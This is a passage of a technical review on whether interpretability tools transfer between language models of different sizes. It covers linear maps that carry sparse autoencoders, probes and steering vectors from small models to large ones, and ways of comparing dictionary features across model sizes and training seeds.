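Width can't be the cause for the 30B-A3B model, because its hidden states have 2,048 entries, the same as the 1.7B model's. The restriction to linear maps doesn't explain much either, since adding a neural network improved the prediction only slightly. About half of the variance in the larger models therefore seems hard to recover from the 1.7B model's hidden state at the matched layer. It could still be present at another layer or in a form that a small network can't extract.

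### Transferring a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a sparse dictionary. It computes how active each feature is and rebuilds the hidden state from the active ones:

$$f(x)=\sigma(xW_e+b_e),\qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x)=f(x)W_d+b_d$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero, and each row of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, Chen and colleagues map the large model's hidden state down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. Because both maps are linear apart from a constant, the three steps collapse into a single new SAE:

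$$W_e'=P_\downarrow W_e,\quad b_e'=b_\downarrow W_e+b_e,\quad W_d'=W_dP_\uparrow,\quad b_d'=b_dP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow$$

The matrices transform the features' directions, and the constants only shift the whole set. The transferred SAE needs no further training, but it explains much less of the large model's hidden states than the original explains of the small model's. In the table, "added loss" is the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's output replaces the hidden state.

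| Pair | Unexplained variance, small model's SAE | Unexplained variance, transferred SAE | Added loss, small model's SAE | Added loss, transferred SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues partly attribute these results to the limit on dimensions, but the round trips suggest that this is a minor cause. Sending the 160M model's hidden states through the same 512 dimensions without an SAE adds a loss of only 0.15. In the Gemma pair, the round trip alone adds 0.30 and the small model's SAE alone adds 0.50, which together nearly account for the transferred SAE's 0.85. In the other two pairs, the transferred SAE adds far more than the sum of the two, probably because an SAE trained on the small model's own states discards the extra details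 that the map down stores in the small model's dimensions.

The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE initialized with the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than one initialized with random weights. Its features also rotated less during training, which suggests that many were already close to useful directions in the larger model.

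This saving accounts for the computation used to fit the maps but assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that fully training an SAE takes $8.2\times10^{16}$ operations for the 70M model and $1.2\times10^{17}$ for the 160M model. Transfer would therefore save roughly 18 to 30% of the total for someone who needs both SAEs, but would increase the total for someone who needs only the larger model's SAE and has to train the small one first. The advantage also shrinks with longer training. In their approximate fits for Pythia, reconstruction error falls with computation to the power −0.14 from the transferred start and −0.16 from a random one.

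### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues divided the small model's features into structural and semantic ones to find out which transfer. They had a language model write five variants of each sentence, with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it activates on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it activates on only some versions, such as one for food.

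They also measured whether each feature plays the same role in both models. For every token, they multiplied the feature's activation by the weight its direction gives to the actual next token. They then correlated the products for the original feature in the small model with those for the transferred feature in the large one.

In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features split into one group that transferred well and another that transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions of a larger model may mostly hold increasingly specific meanings, while the more structural core of language modelling stays similar. This would support the view that a small model's representations are a coarser version of a large model's.

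The experiment only weakly supports that suggestion, because it starts from the small model's features and so can't detect a feature that only the large model has. The large model also seems to lack the semantic features that transferred poorly, and the coarser-version account predicts few features that only the small model has. GPT-2 medium could still have these features if the maps failed to carry them, which Chen and colleagues' explanation makes plausible. Structural features are active more often, so they account for more variance, and maps trained on squared error preserve them first. The same bias would make rare semantic features transfer poorly even between two models that represent them equally well.

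The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed somewhat similar patterns. The measure is correlational in all three pairs, so it doesn't show that a transferred feature causes the same predictions. The classification is also noisy, since a feature that activates only on the word "But" counts as structural if every variant begins with "But". A better way to test whether the small model has a coarser version of the large model's features would be to transfer the large model's features to the small model and check whether the specific ones fail to transfer most often.

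A few features with known functions kept those functions after transfer. Two features in GPT-2 small write mostly to directions that barely affect which token the model prefers, and researchers associate such features with adjusting the model's confidence. Both still wrote mostly to such directions in GPT-2 medium. Another feature deactivated an attention head by directing its attention to the start of the text. After transfer, it did the same to one head in GPT-2 medium but had the opposite effect on another.

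### Probes and language steering

A linear map can also carry single directions. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M and applied them to hidden states mapped down from the 160M model. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the 160M model itself. Probes that used only a few SAE features also transferred on most datasets, but those for programming languages and human languages worked poorly until they were retrained on the larger model.

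A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when the hidden state is shifted along it. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed one as the average difference between hidden states on text in that language and on English text. They used it to make Gemma-2 answer English prompts in that language. The table compares vectors computed in the 9B model with vectors mapped from the 2B model.

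| Target language | Answers in the target language, 9B model's own vector | Answers in the target language, vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |

The averages over all 20 languages, 32% for the model's own vectors and 22% for the transferred ones, don't show this variation. The French and Portuguese results show that the 9B model's own vectors are not a reliable upper limit. The transferred vector steers the model into French, so the problem must have been the vector computed in the 9B model or the strength used.

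Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in the web text Chen and colleagues used to train the maps. That text is mostly English and contains little Greek or Czech, so the failures may be due more to the maps than to the models. Steering vectors for format instructions, such as writing in capitals, also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause, because those vectors came from chat prompts with special markers that don't occur in the web text.

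### Steering through the output vocabulary

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes the general claim behind these experiments, that a linear map connects the hidden states of two models at suitable layers if the models share training data and a tokenizer. In its framework, both models project the same universal features into spaces of different width. This explains why a linear map between them could exist if neither projection loses anything important. But if the small model's projection merges features that the large model keeps apart, no map to the large model can separate them again, so the framework doesn't guarantee that features transfer from a small model to a large one.

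The paper tests the hypothesis by steering Gemma-2 9B on multiple-choice tasks with vectors from the 2B model. On most tasks, the 9B model's preferences under these vectors correlated strongly with its preferences under its own vectors. But the correlation is computed across questions, and a model that prefers one answer without steering may still prefer it with weak steering. Two ineffective vectors could therefore also produce a high correlation, and only a comparison with random vectors would rule this out.

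The paper also uses evidence from SAEs trained separately on the two models. A linear map from the 9B model's feature directions to the 2B model's left an error of 114, which the paper describes as small. If the feature directions have unit length, as is usual, the full matrix of 16,384 directions has a Frobenius norm of 128, and fitting the same map to unrelated directions would leave an error of about 113, so the result is no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because nothing makes feature 1 in one SAE correspond to feature 1 in the other.

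Steering vectors can also transfer without any map between hidden states. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that models of different sizes assign to the same 20,000 tokens. In GPT-2 and in the output vectors of Llama 3, the cosine similarities between tokens correlated strongly across sizes. The correlations were low for Gemma 2 and for the input vectors of Llama 3 models that use separate input and output tables.

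Lee and colleagues then fitted a linear map between two models' output vectors and used it to carry steering vectors from one model's middle layers to the other model. In most cases, vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B affected the 8B model much as its own vectors did. Vectors carried between GPT-2 sizes also reduced toxic text. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had earlier used the same idea to carry a steering matrix from GPT-2 large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters.

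These results weaken the argument that successful steering shows matching features in the middle layers. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a direction that favours certain output tokens can affect the prediction even if the middle layers don't use it. For instance, a vector that steers against short-sighted choices lies close to the output vectors for tokens such as "wait" and "waiting". Such a vector could work in two models just because their output vectors are similar. The smaller Llama models may also share a parent with the 8B model, which could partly explain the Llama result.

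Transfer doesn't seem to depend much on whether a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. Murphy and Brostow carried word-effect directions between language models from different families but of similar size. A pure rotation, fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others, produced 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map.

Without a map, similar models can fail to share directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained models on number sequences generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model that had a cat-related trait. This training made the trait 65.7 percentage points more common in another copy of the 7B model, but changed its frequency by between −3.7 and +0.7 points in four other sizes of the family. The experiment involved training rather than steering, but it fits the view that each size stores its features in its own coordinates.

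### Maps fail outside their training text

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether the text used to fit a map explains such failures. They used 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, and fitted maps for all 110 ordered pairs.

One of the tools they transferred was a correctness direction, the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction. If $E$ is the accuracy, the recovery of a transferred direction is

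$$R=\frac{E_{\text{transferred}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. A recovery of 100% means that the transferred direction works as well as one built in the target model. They tested it on science exam questions (ARC) and questions about popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and also transferred a probe for whether a film review is positive.

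| Text used to fit the map | Recovery, ARC | Recovery, TruthfulQA | Accuracy of the sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine areas | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled examples of the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar examples from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

Once the map was fitted on data that included reviews, the transferred sentiment probes matched the target models' own, which averaged 89.5%. The ARC figure in the first row is low even though the ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC. The map was fitted on questions alone, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer.

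This is partly caused by how such maps are fitted. Armstrong and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If the training states have a total squared variation of $s$ along some direction, the penalty multiplies what the map carries in that direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The map therefore carries almost nothing along directions in which the training texts barely vary. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this shrinkage is the only systematic error if the true relation between the two models is linear on the relevant texts. The same effect could explain why Greek and Czech steering failed in Gemma-2, although nobody appears to have refitted those maps on multilingual text.

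How well a map predicts hidden states also depends on the text used to fit it. At mid depth, a map fitted on one subject explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that subject, but on other subjects it did much worse than predicting their average hidden state. A single map fitted on all nine subjects did nearly as well as the nine separate ones, so the relation between two models doesn't seem to differ fundamentally from subject to subject. A map that explains less than half the variance can still carry a useful direction almost completely, so the unexplained variance evidently matters little for these tasks.

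With task examples included, recovery on TruthfulQA was about the same within and between families and didn't depend on the difference in size. Recovery was 98%, which left almost no room for variation, so this is weak evidence against convergence with size. On ARC, recovery depended on the source model's size. Every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86% on average, while the two smallest, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovered between −25% and 89% depending on the target. The correctness direction from each of these two models hardly helped on ARC even when applied to the same model. A map can't carry over a distinction that the small model represents poorly, and the coarser-version account predicts this kind of failure.

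### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* leaves open whether a 100M model could steer a 70B one, and the part of that range below 1B remains largely untested. Above that size, Vitenko carried a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models as large as 235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 140 times as many parameters. The direction makes a model more likely to continue its solution when it would otherwise stop to check its work. With its strength tuned for each model, it shortened answers to 400 mathematics questions by 30 to 35% in the three larger models. Random directions sent through the same maps made answers 4 to 7% longer, so the shortening came from the direction, not the maps.

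The side effects transferred too. On hard competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size, including the 1.7B model.

Reading the larger models with a tool built for the small one was less successful. Vitenko had trained a pair of models to describe the 1.7B model's hidden states in words and rebuild them from those descriptions. The rebuilt states explained 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model, but only 33% in the 8B model and 39% in the 30B-A3B model after linear mapping.

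The descriptions also revealed little that was specific to the larger models. Vitenko examined points where the 1.7B model and a larger one were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start checking their work. The differences between the descriptions of their hidden states correlated only weakly with this disagreement (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19). Measuring the mapped hidden states directly along the steering direction gave higher correlations, 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B-A3B model. The maps preserved some information about how the larger models differ from the small one, but the descriptions produced by the small model's tool left out much of it.

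## Whether dictionary features recur across sizes

A dictionary carried over from a small model can't reveal features that only the large model has, so researchers also train a separate SAE on each model and look for features that appear in both dictionaries. The main difficulty is that two dictionaries trained on the same model also differ, so a feature may lack a counterpart because of SAE training rather than model size.

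### Training and pairing two dictionaries

To train an SAE, researchers run a language model on a large body of text and record the hidden state $x$ at one layer for every token. The language model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce

$$\lVert x-\mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert^2+\beta\sum_j f_j(x)$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero. Many recent SAEs use a rule called TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Researchers usually hold every feature's direction at unit length. Otherwise, the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

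Dictionary features have an arbitrary order, so a comparison of two dictionaries has to begin by pairing their features. If both dictionaries describe the same model, researchers can pair features whose directions have a high cosine similarity. This doesn't work for two models of different widths, because their directions have different numbers of entries.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) pair features by their activations instead. They run the same text through both models and correlate the activations of each feature in one dictionary with those of each feature in the other, token by token. They then pair each feature with the one it correlates with most. Both models must use the same tokenizer so that the activations refer to the same tokens.

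They then discard four groups of pairs:

- pairs in which a feature responds strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding
- pairs whose strongest activations have no word in common
- pairs with a correlation below 0.1
- pairs in which several features have the same partner

They drop punctuation features because the hidden state at an exclamation mark may hold information about the preceding words. In a matched pair, one feature could respond to exclamation marks after names and the other to exclamation marks after mentions of food.

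The remaining pairs form two tables, one per model, in which each row is a feature's direction and paired features are in the same row of each table. Lan and colleagues compare the tables using SVCCA and RSA. Other studies apply these measures to hidden states, with one row per input instead of one per feature. A high score means that the features' directions are related to each other in similar ways in both models.

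### Small and large models have similar sets of paired features

Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M using public dictionaries from EleutherAI with 32,768 features each. Layers 2 and 3 of the 70M model most resembled layers 4 to 7 of the 160M model, and the 70M model's last layer most resembled the 160M model's later layers. The models have 6 and 12 layers respectively, so this roughly fits the stretched-computation account.

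Layer 11 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. Shuffling the pairing lowered the scores to 0.009 and 0.0004. The low RSA score may be weak evidence about how similar the models are, because most directions in a dictionary are nearly perpendicular to one another. The distances between them are therefore almost equal, and small errors can change their rank order.

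These scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters. With the public dictionaries, Lan and colleagues report keeping 20 to 30% of pairs in one summary and 10 to 30% in another. Their counts for Pythia are lower, from 1,880 to 7,553 of the 32,768 features depending on the layers, averaging 13%. With dictionaries they trained themselves, on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion, they kept only 2 to 4%.

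The share of surviving pairs also doesn't estimate how many features recur, because the filters remove punctuation features that both models may have, and a correlation cutoff of 0.1 is low enough to admit false matches. An SVCCA score of 0.70 on a fifth of the features therefore leaves open whether most of the others have counterparts or almost none do. The filters can also raise the score. In a test with two dictionaries of the same one-layer model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94.

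Lan and colleagues also checked whether any dictionary trained on text would give similar results. They trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M in which all weights except the word vectors were random, and compared them with SAEs trained on the trained model. Only 1% of pairs survived, and those had very low scores. This is good evidence that the similarity depends on what the models learned. But the test compares a trained model with an untrained one, and two untrained models of different sizes might resemble each other more. In Usama and Chang's CKA comparisons, untrained models scored higher with one another than trained models did.

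Groups of features for related words also matched well between the two Pythia models. At layers 3 and 5, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for 24 emotion features, 0.72 for 32 country features and 0.59 for 228 features related to time. Shuffled pairs within these groups scored between 0.05 and 0.15. So the models arrange some common concepts similarly, but the groups are too broad to show whether the larger model makes finer distinctions within them.

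### *Semantic Convergence* on Gemma-2 2B and 9B

Son, Rathore and colleagues (*Semantic Convergence*, 2025) examined the same two Gemma models with nearly the same method, so their study is closer to a replication than to a separate test. They repeatedly paired the two most strongly correlated features that were still unpaired, so each feature had at most one partner.

| Layers compared | SVCCA | RSA |
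|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 of 2B and layer 19 of 9B, the best match | 0.73 | At most 0.22 |
| Other pairs of middle layers | 0.64–0.71 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Early layers | About 0.35 | Below 0.08 |
| Layer 39 of 9B, averaged over layers of 2B | 0.37 | Lower than in the middle |

Random pairings had average SVCCA scores between 0.005 and 0.034. Allowing several features to share a partner lowered the best score slightly, to 0.69.

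The activations of individual features ranked the layers differently. After filtering, the average correlation between paired features was highest for layers 2, 6 and 22 of the 2B model matched with layers 2, 6 and 39 of the 9B model, respectively. Son and colleagues also tested layer 6 of the 2B model against layer 10 of the 9B model, which is at the same relative depth. The stronger match between the two layer 6s fits the idea that early layers correspond one-to-one and only the later layers of the smaller model each correspond to several layers of the larger one. Early features may also be easier to match because many of them respond to single words.

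Son and colleagues also pooled features from two groups of words. At layer 10 of both models, emotion and time features together had an SVCCA score of 0.62, and nature and people features had 0.63. Country and people features scored only 0.03, below the shuffled average of 0.13. Son and colleagues suggest that the models are unlikely to group countries with people. This explanation is doubtful because pooling two lists of features doesn't require the models to combine the concepts. The country and people score also comes from a different pair of layers, 10 and 19. Poor feature matching could also explain the low score, since one SVCCA score in Lan and colleagues' Pythia results rose from 0.03 to 0.35 once they removed features that shared a partner.

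Another test used phrases that join words from two groups, such as "happy child". Limited computing power restricted the test to one combination, emotions and time. Layer 6 of the 2B model scored 0.27 with layer 2 of the 9B model and 0.53 with layer 10, compared with 0.02 for shuffled pairs. In early layers, the combination scored well above emotions or time alone. Son and colleagues conclude that early layers represent phrases more strongly than single words, but one combination is too little evidence for a general claim.

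### Two dictionaries of one model share only some features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed for the SAE's initial weights. They matched features one-to-one, once by the weights that compute the activations and once by the features' directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

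Two dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their features, and two with 32,768 features, trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so each dictionary probably misses some of the model's features.

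This sets a ceiling for comparisons between sizes. If two dictionaries of one model share 30% of their features, finding 27% of a small model's features in a larger one would be close to the best possible result. A simple correction divides the recurrence between sizes by the recurrence between seeds:

$$\text{adjusted recurrence}=\frac{R_{AB}}{(R_{AA}+R_{BB})/2}$$

Here $R_{AB}$ is the share of features that recur between models A and B, and $R_{AA}$ and $R_{BB}$ are the shares that recur between two dictionaries of the same model.

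Without this correction, researchers could see a trend with size where none exists. Suppose 24% of features recur between Pythia-70M and 160M, and 31% between 1.4B and 6.9B. The larger models would seem to have more in common. But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that recurrence between seeds was 47% and 49% for the two smaller models and 63% and 62% for the two larger ones. The adjusted recurrence would then be about half for both pairs, and the whole trend would come from the dictionaries.

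The rise in Delisle and Tan's figures may be due to their settings. They made each dictionary four times as large as the model's width but always allowed 64 active features per token, which is 3.1% of the dictionary for Pythia-70M and 0.4% for Pythia-6.9B. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features lowers recurrence, which could explain the lower figures for small models. But Paulo and Belrose also found the opposite trend, that smaller models tend to share more features. The ceiling therefore has to be measured for each pair of models, with the same settings as the comparison between sizes.

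Both rates also need the same matching rule. The figures for recurrence between seeds were calculated with cosine similarity, which can't be computed between models of different widths, so a fair correction would use activation correlations throughout. Lan and colleagues come closest to doing this. With their matching method, two dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.376 at the same layer, where a dictionary compared with itself scores 1. But these dictionaries were poorly trained, so 0.376 isn't the ceiling for the score of 0.70 between the Gemma models.

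Measuring such a ceiling for Gemma would require training new dictionaries, because every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection, which Lan and colleagues used, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned this from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

### Some features recur almost always and others almost never

Dividing by an average rate ignores that some features are much more likely to recur than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one dictionary had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

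A better comparison between sizes would therefore use only features that recur across seeds. Researchers could train several dictionaries on Pythia-410M, keep the features that appear in nearly all of them, and look for those features in several dictionaries trained on Pythia-1.4B. If a feature had no counterpart in the Pythia-1.4B dictionaries, the cause would more likely be the difference between the models than the seed.

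The unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features, and they more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. On the coarser-version account, a small model lacks the large model's rarer features, but even a second dictionary of the same model tends to miss rare features. Their absence from the small model's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the small model lacks them.

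Counting matched features can understate what two dictionaries have in common, because the information carried by unmatched features may still be present in both. For example, three perpendicular directions can be rotated so that every new direction has a cosine of at most 0.67 with every old one. Under a threshold of 0.7, none of the three would count as shared, although both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features as a group spanned similar subspaces in different runs.

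### One dominant direction makes the most important features unstable

Delisle and Tan traced part of the instability to massive activations, a few entries of the hidden state with extremely large values. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, $v$.

An SAE can rebuild a hidden state that lies $a$ units along $v$ by using one feature in that direction with activation $a$. It can also use two features,

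$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,$$

each with activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The parts along $u$ cancel. TopK training doesn't penalise large activations, so both solutions are equally good, and different seeds can lead to unrelated choices of $u$. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because the activations of the two features add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is more than $a$.

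Such features make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but removing one upsets the cancellation and can damage the language model's predictions. They therefore rank among the most important features when researchers measure importance by how much the loss increases after removing a feature. To correct for this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the hidden states before training the SAE, then added it back to the output. The table gives the percentage of features that recurred between seeds. The last column is for SAEs with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

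| Model | Top 50, standard TopK | Top 50, corrected | All features, standard TopK | All features, corrected | All features, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 47.5 | 81.0 | 47.0 | 45.5 | – |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 83.0 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 78.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 58.7 | 83.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 95.5 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 87.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 71.3 |
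| Gemma-2 9B | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 | 60.6 | About 72 |

The correction makes the most important Pythia features far more reproducible but barely changes recurrence across the whole dictionary. If researchers took the 50 most important features of Pythia-6.9B from a standard dictionary and looked for them in smaller models, they would mostly be looking for features that arose by chance from one seed. Gemma-2 is less affected because less of its variance lies along one direction.

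An L1 penalty also raises recurrence for the whole dictionary. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one to TopK raised recurrence from about 62% to 79%, while reconstruction error outside the dominant direction increased by less than 3%. With L1-trained dictionaries, the maximum possible recurrence between sizes would therefore be higher. Recurrence rises with size in Pythia even with the penalty, so the correction for seeds would still be necessary.

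### Crowded features are more stable

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features in Pythia-70M were more likely to recur across three seeds if they had closer neighbours in the same dictionary. They measured closeness as the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours. They had expected the opposite, because many similar directions could serve equally well in crowded parts of a dictionary.

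Ranking features by crowding alone placed a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. A classifier that combined crowding, frequency and four other properties reached 87%. Matched features were usually active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-closest candidates had correlations near zero. This is evidence against the possibility that features in crowded regions count as stable only because some other feature happens to lie nearby.

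The classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked almost as well on Pythia-160M and 410M as classifiers trained on those models, so the properties that make a feature stable seem similar across the three sizes. This doesn't show that the features themselves are the same, because the classifier's inputs don't include what a feature responds to. Researchers could use the classifier to select likely stable features without training many dictionaries, but it doesn't make features recur more often.

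### Short training makes dictionaries less reproducible

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the percentage of features shared with the reference for two types of SAE on Gemma-2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

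| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed hidden states nearly as well as the reference, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary's features are reproducible. The percentages may also overstate recurrence between independent runs. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs started from the same weights.

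Lim and colleagues found a similar effect of training length in Pythia-70M. When they left out features that recurred in only some seeds, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion. Lan and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on 100 million tokens, so short training is a likely reason they could keep so few pairs. The small number of pairs is therefore weak evidence that the two Pythia models share few features.

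More training doesn't always solve the problem. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with 256 active features per token, only 3.4% of features were stable even after training on 1 billion tokens, compared with 64% in the SAEs with 64 active features per token. Many features in the first group never activated, but only about 16% of those that did were stable.

### A larger dictionary can imitate a larger model

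Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries of the same model share a smaller fraction of their features. They also describe earlier findings on feature splitting, in which several more specific features in a large dictionary replace one feature in a small one. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for puppies, working dogs and dog breeds.

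The coarser-version account predicts that a single feature in a small model will split into several in a large one. Enlarging the dictionary can also split features. If researchers train a dictionary of 4,000 features on the small model and one of 16,000 on the large model, they can't tell whether a dog feature has split because the model is larger or because the dictionary is.

No choice of dictionary size avoids this problem. If the dictionary grows in proportion to the model's width, as in Delisle and Tan's study, the larger model's dictionary has more features and may split them more finely. If both dictionaries are the same size, as in Lan and colleagues' comparison of Pythia-70M and 160M, the dictionary for a larger model that represents more features may have to omit or merge more of them.

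Researchers could separate the effect of dictionary size from that of model size by training dictionaries of several sizes on each model. If the small model's dog feature also splits when its dictionary grows from 4,000 to 16,000 features, the split doesn't require a larger model. If the feature stays whole in every dictionary of the small model but splits in dictionaries of the same sizes on the large model, the model is more likely the cause.

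Lan and colleagues varied dictionary sizes for both Pythia models and saw no clear trend in similarity. This was a weak test because they used their own briefly trained dictionaries and didn't measure splitting. Their filter may also remove the most relevant evidence. When several features in one model share a partner in the other, the partner may have split, but the filter discards all such pairs. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it reduced the pairs from 16,326 to 6,762. Comparing how often features share a partner in each direction would show whether the larger model tends to have the finer features. Researchers can also look for splitting in single neurons, which doesn't require choosing a dictionary size.

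### Dictionaries trained jointly on two models

A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by learning one dictionary for several models at once. It reads all the models' hidden states for a token, computes a single activation for each feature, and rebuilds each model's hidden state using that model's own set of directions:

$$z=\sigma\Big(\sum_m W_m h_m+b\Big),\qquad \hat h_m=D_m z$$

Here $h_m$ is model $m$'s hidden state, $z$ holds the feature activations, and the columns of $D_m$ are the feature directions in that model. A feature is specific to one model if its direction is long in that model and close to zero in length in the other, and shared if its directions have similar lengths in both.

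The models can have different widths, as long as their hidden states are rescaled so that neither model dominates the training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for pairs of models from different families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The rescaling gives the median hidden state of each model a length of $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two widths.

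No one appears to have published a crosscoder trained on two sizes of Pythia, OPT or another family of base models. The closest work is *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), in which Yu, Ye and colleagues study how a 1.5B model changes when it learns from a 7B teacher. Both are Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text. The crosscoder takes three middle-layer hidden states as input: the student's before distillation, the student's after distillation, and the teacher's.

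For feature $j$, they measure model $m$'s share by the length of its direction, adjusted for the model's width $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{share}(m,j)=\frac{\lVert d_{mj}\rVert_1/\sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'}\lVert d_{m'j}\rVert_1/\sqrt{n_{m'}}}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A model dominates a feature if its share exceeds 0.5. The two 7B teachers that Yu and colleagues tested dominated only 42 and 30 features. Taken at face value, this suggests that the 7B models have very few features of their own, which would count against the coarser-version account.

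However, the design makes it hard to find features specific to one size. Because the student appears twice, the teacher dominates a feature only if its adjusted direction is longer than the student's two combined. A feature that only the student had would be split almost evenly between its two copies, with a share of about 0.5 each, so it would barely register as belonging to either. Training also favors shared features, because a shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error for all three hidden states, while one specific to the teacher helps with only one. Finer features of the 7B model could be missing from the dictionary and add to its reconstruction error instead.

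Joint dictionaries also depend on the seed. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B and found that only 3 to 4% of the 50 most important features recurred across seeds. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised the share to between 83 and 93%.

To test the effect of size directly, researchers could train one crosscoder on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and another on two 410M models from different seeds. The second crosscoder would show how many features seem specific to one model even when both are the same size. Only the additional model-specific features in the first crosscoder could be due to the difference in size. Repeating both with several SAE seeds would show which of the size-specific features are reproducible.

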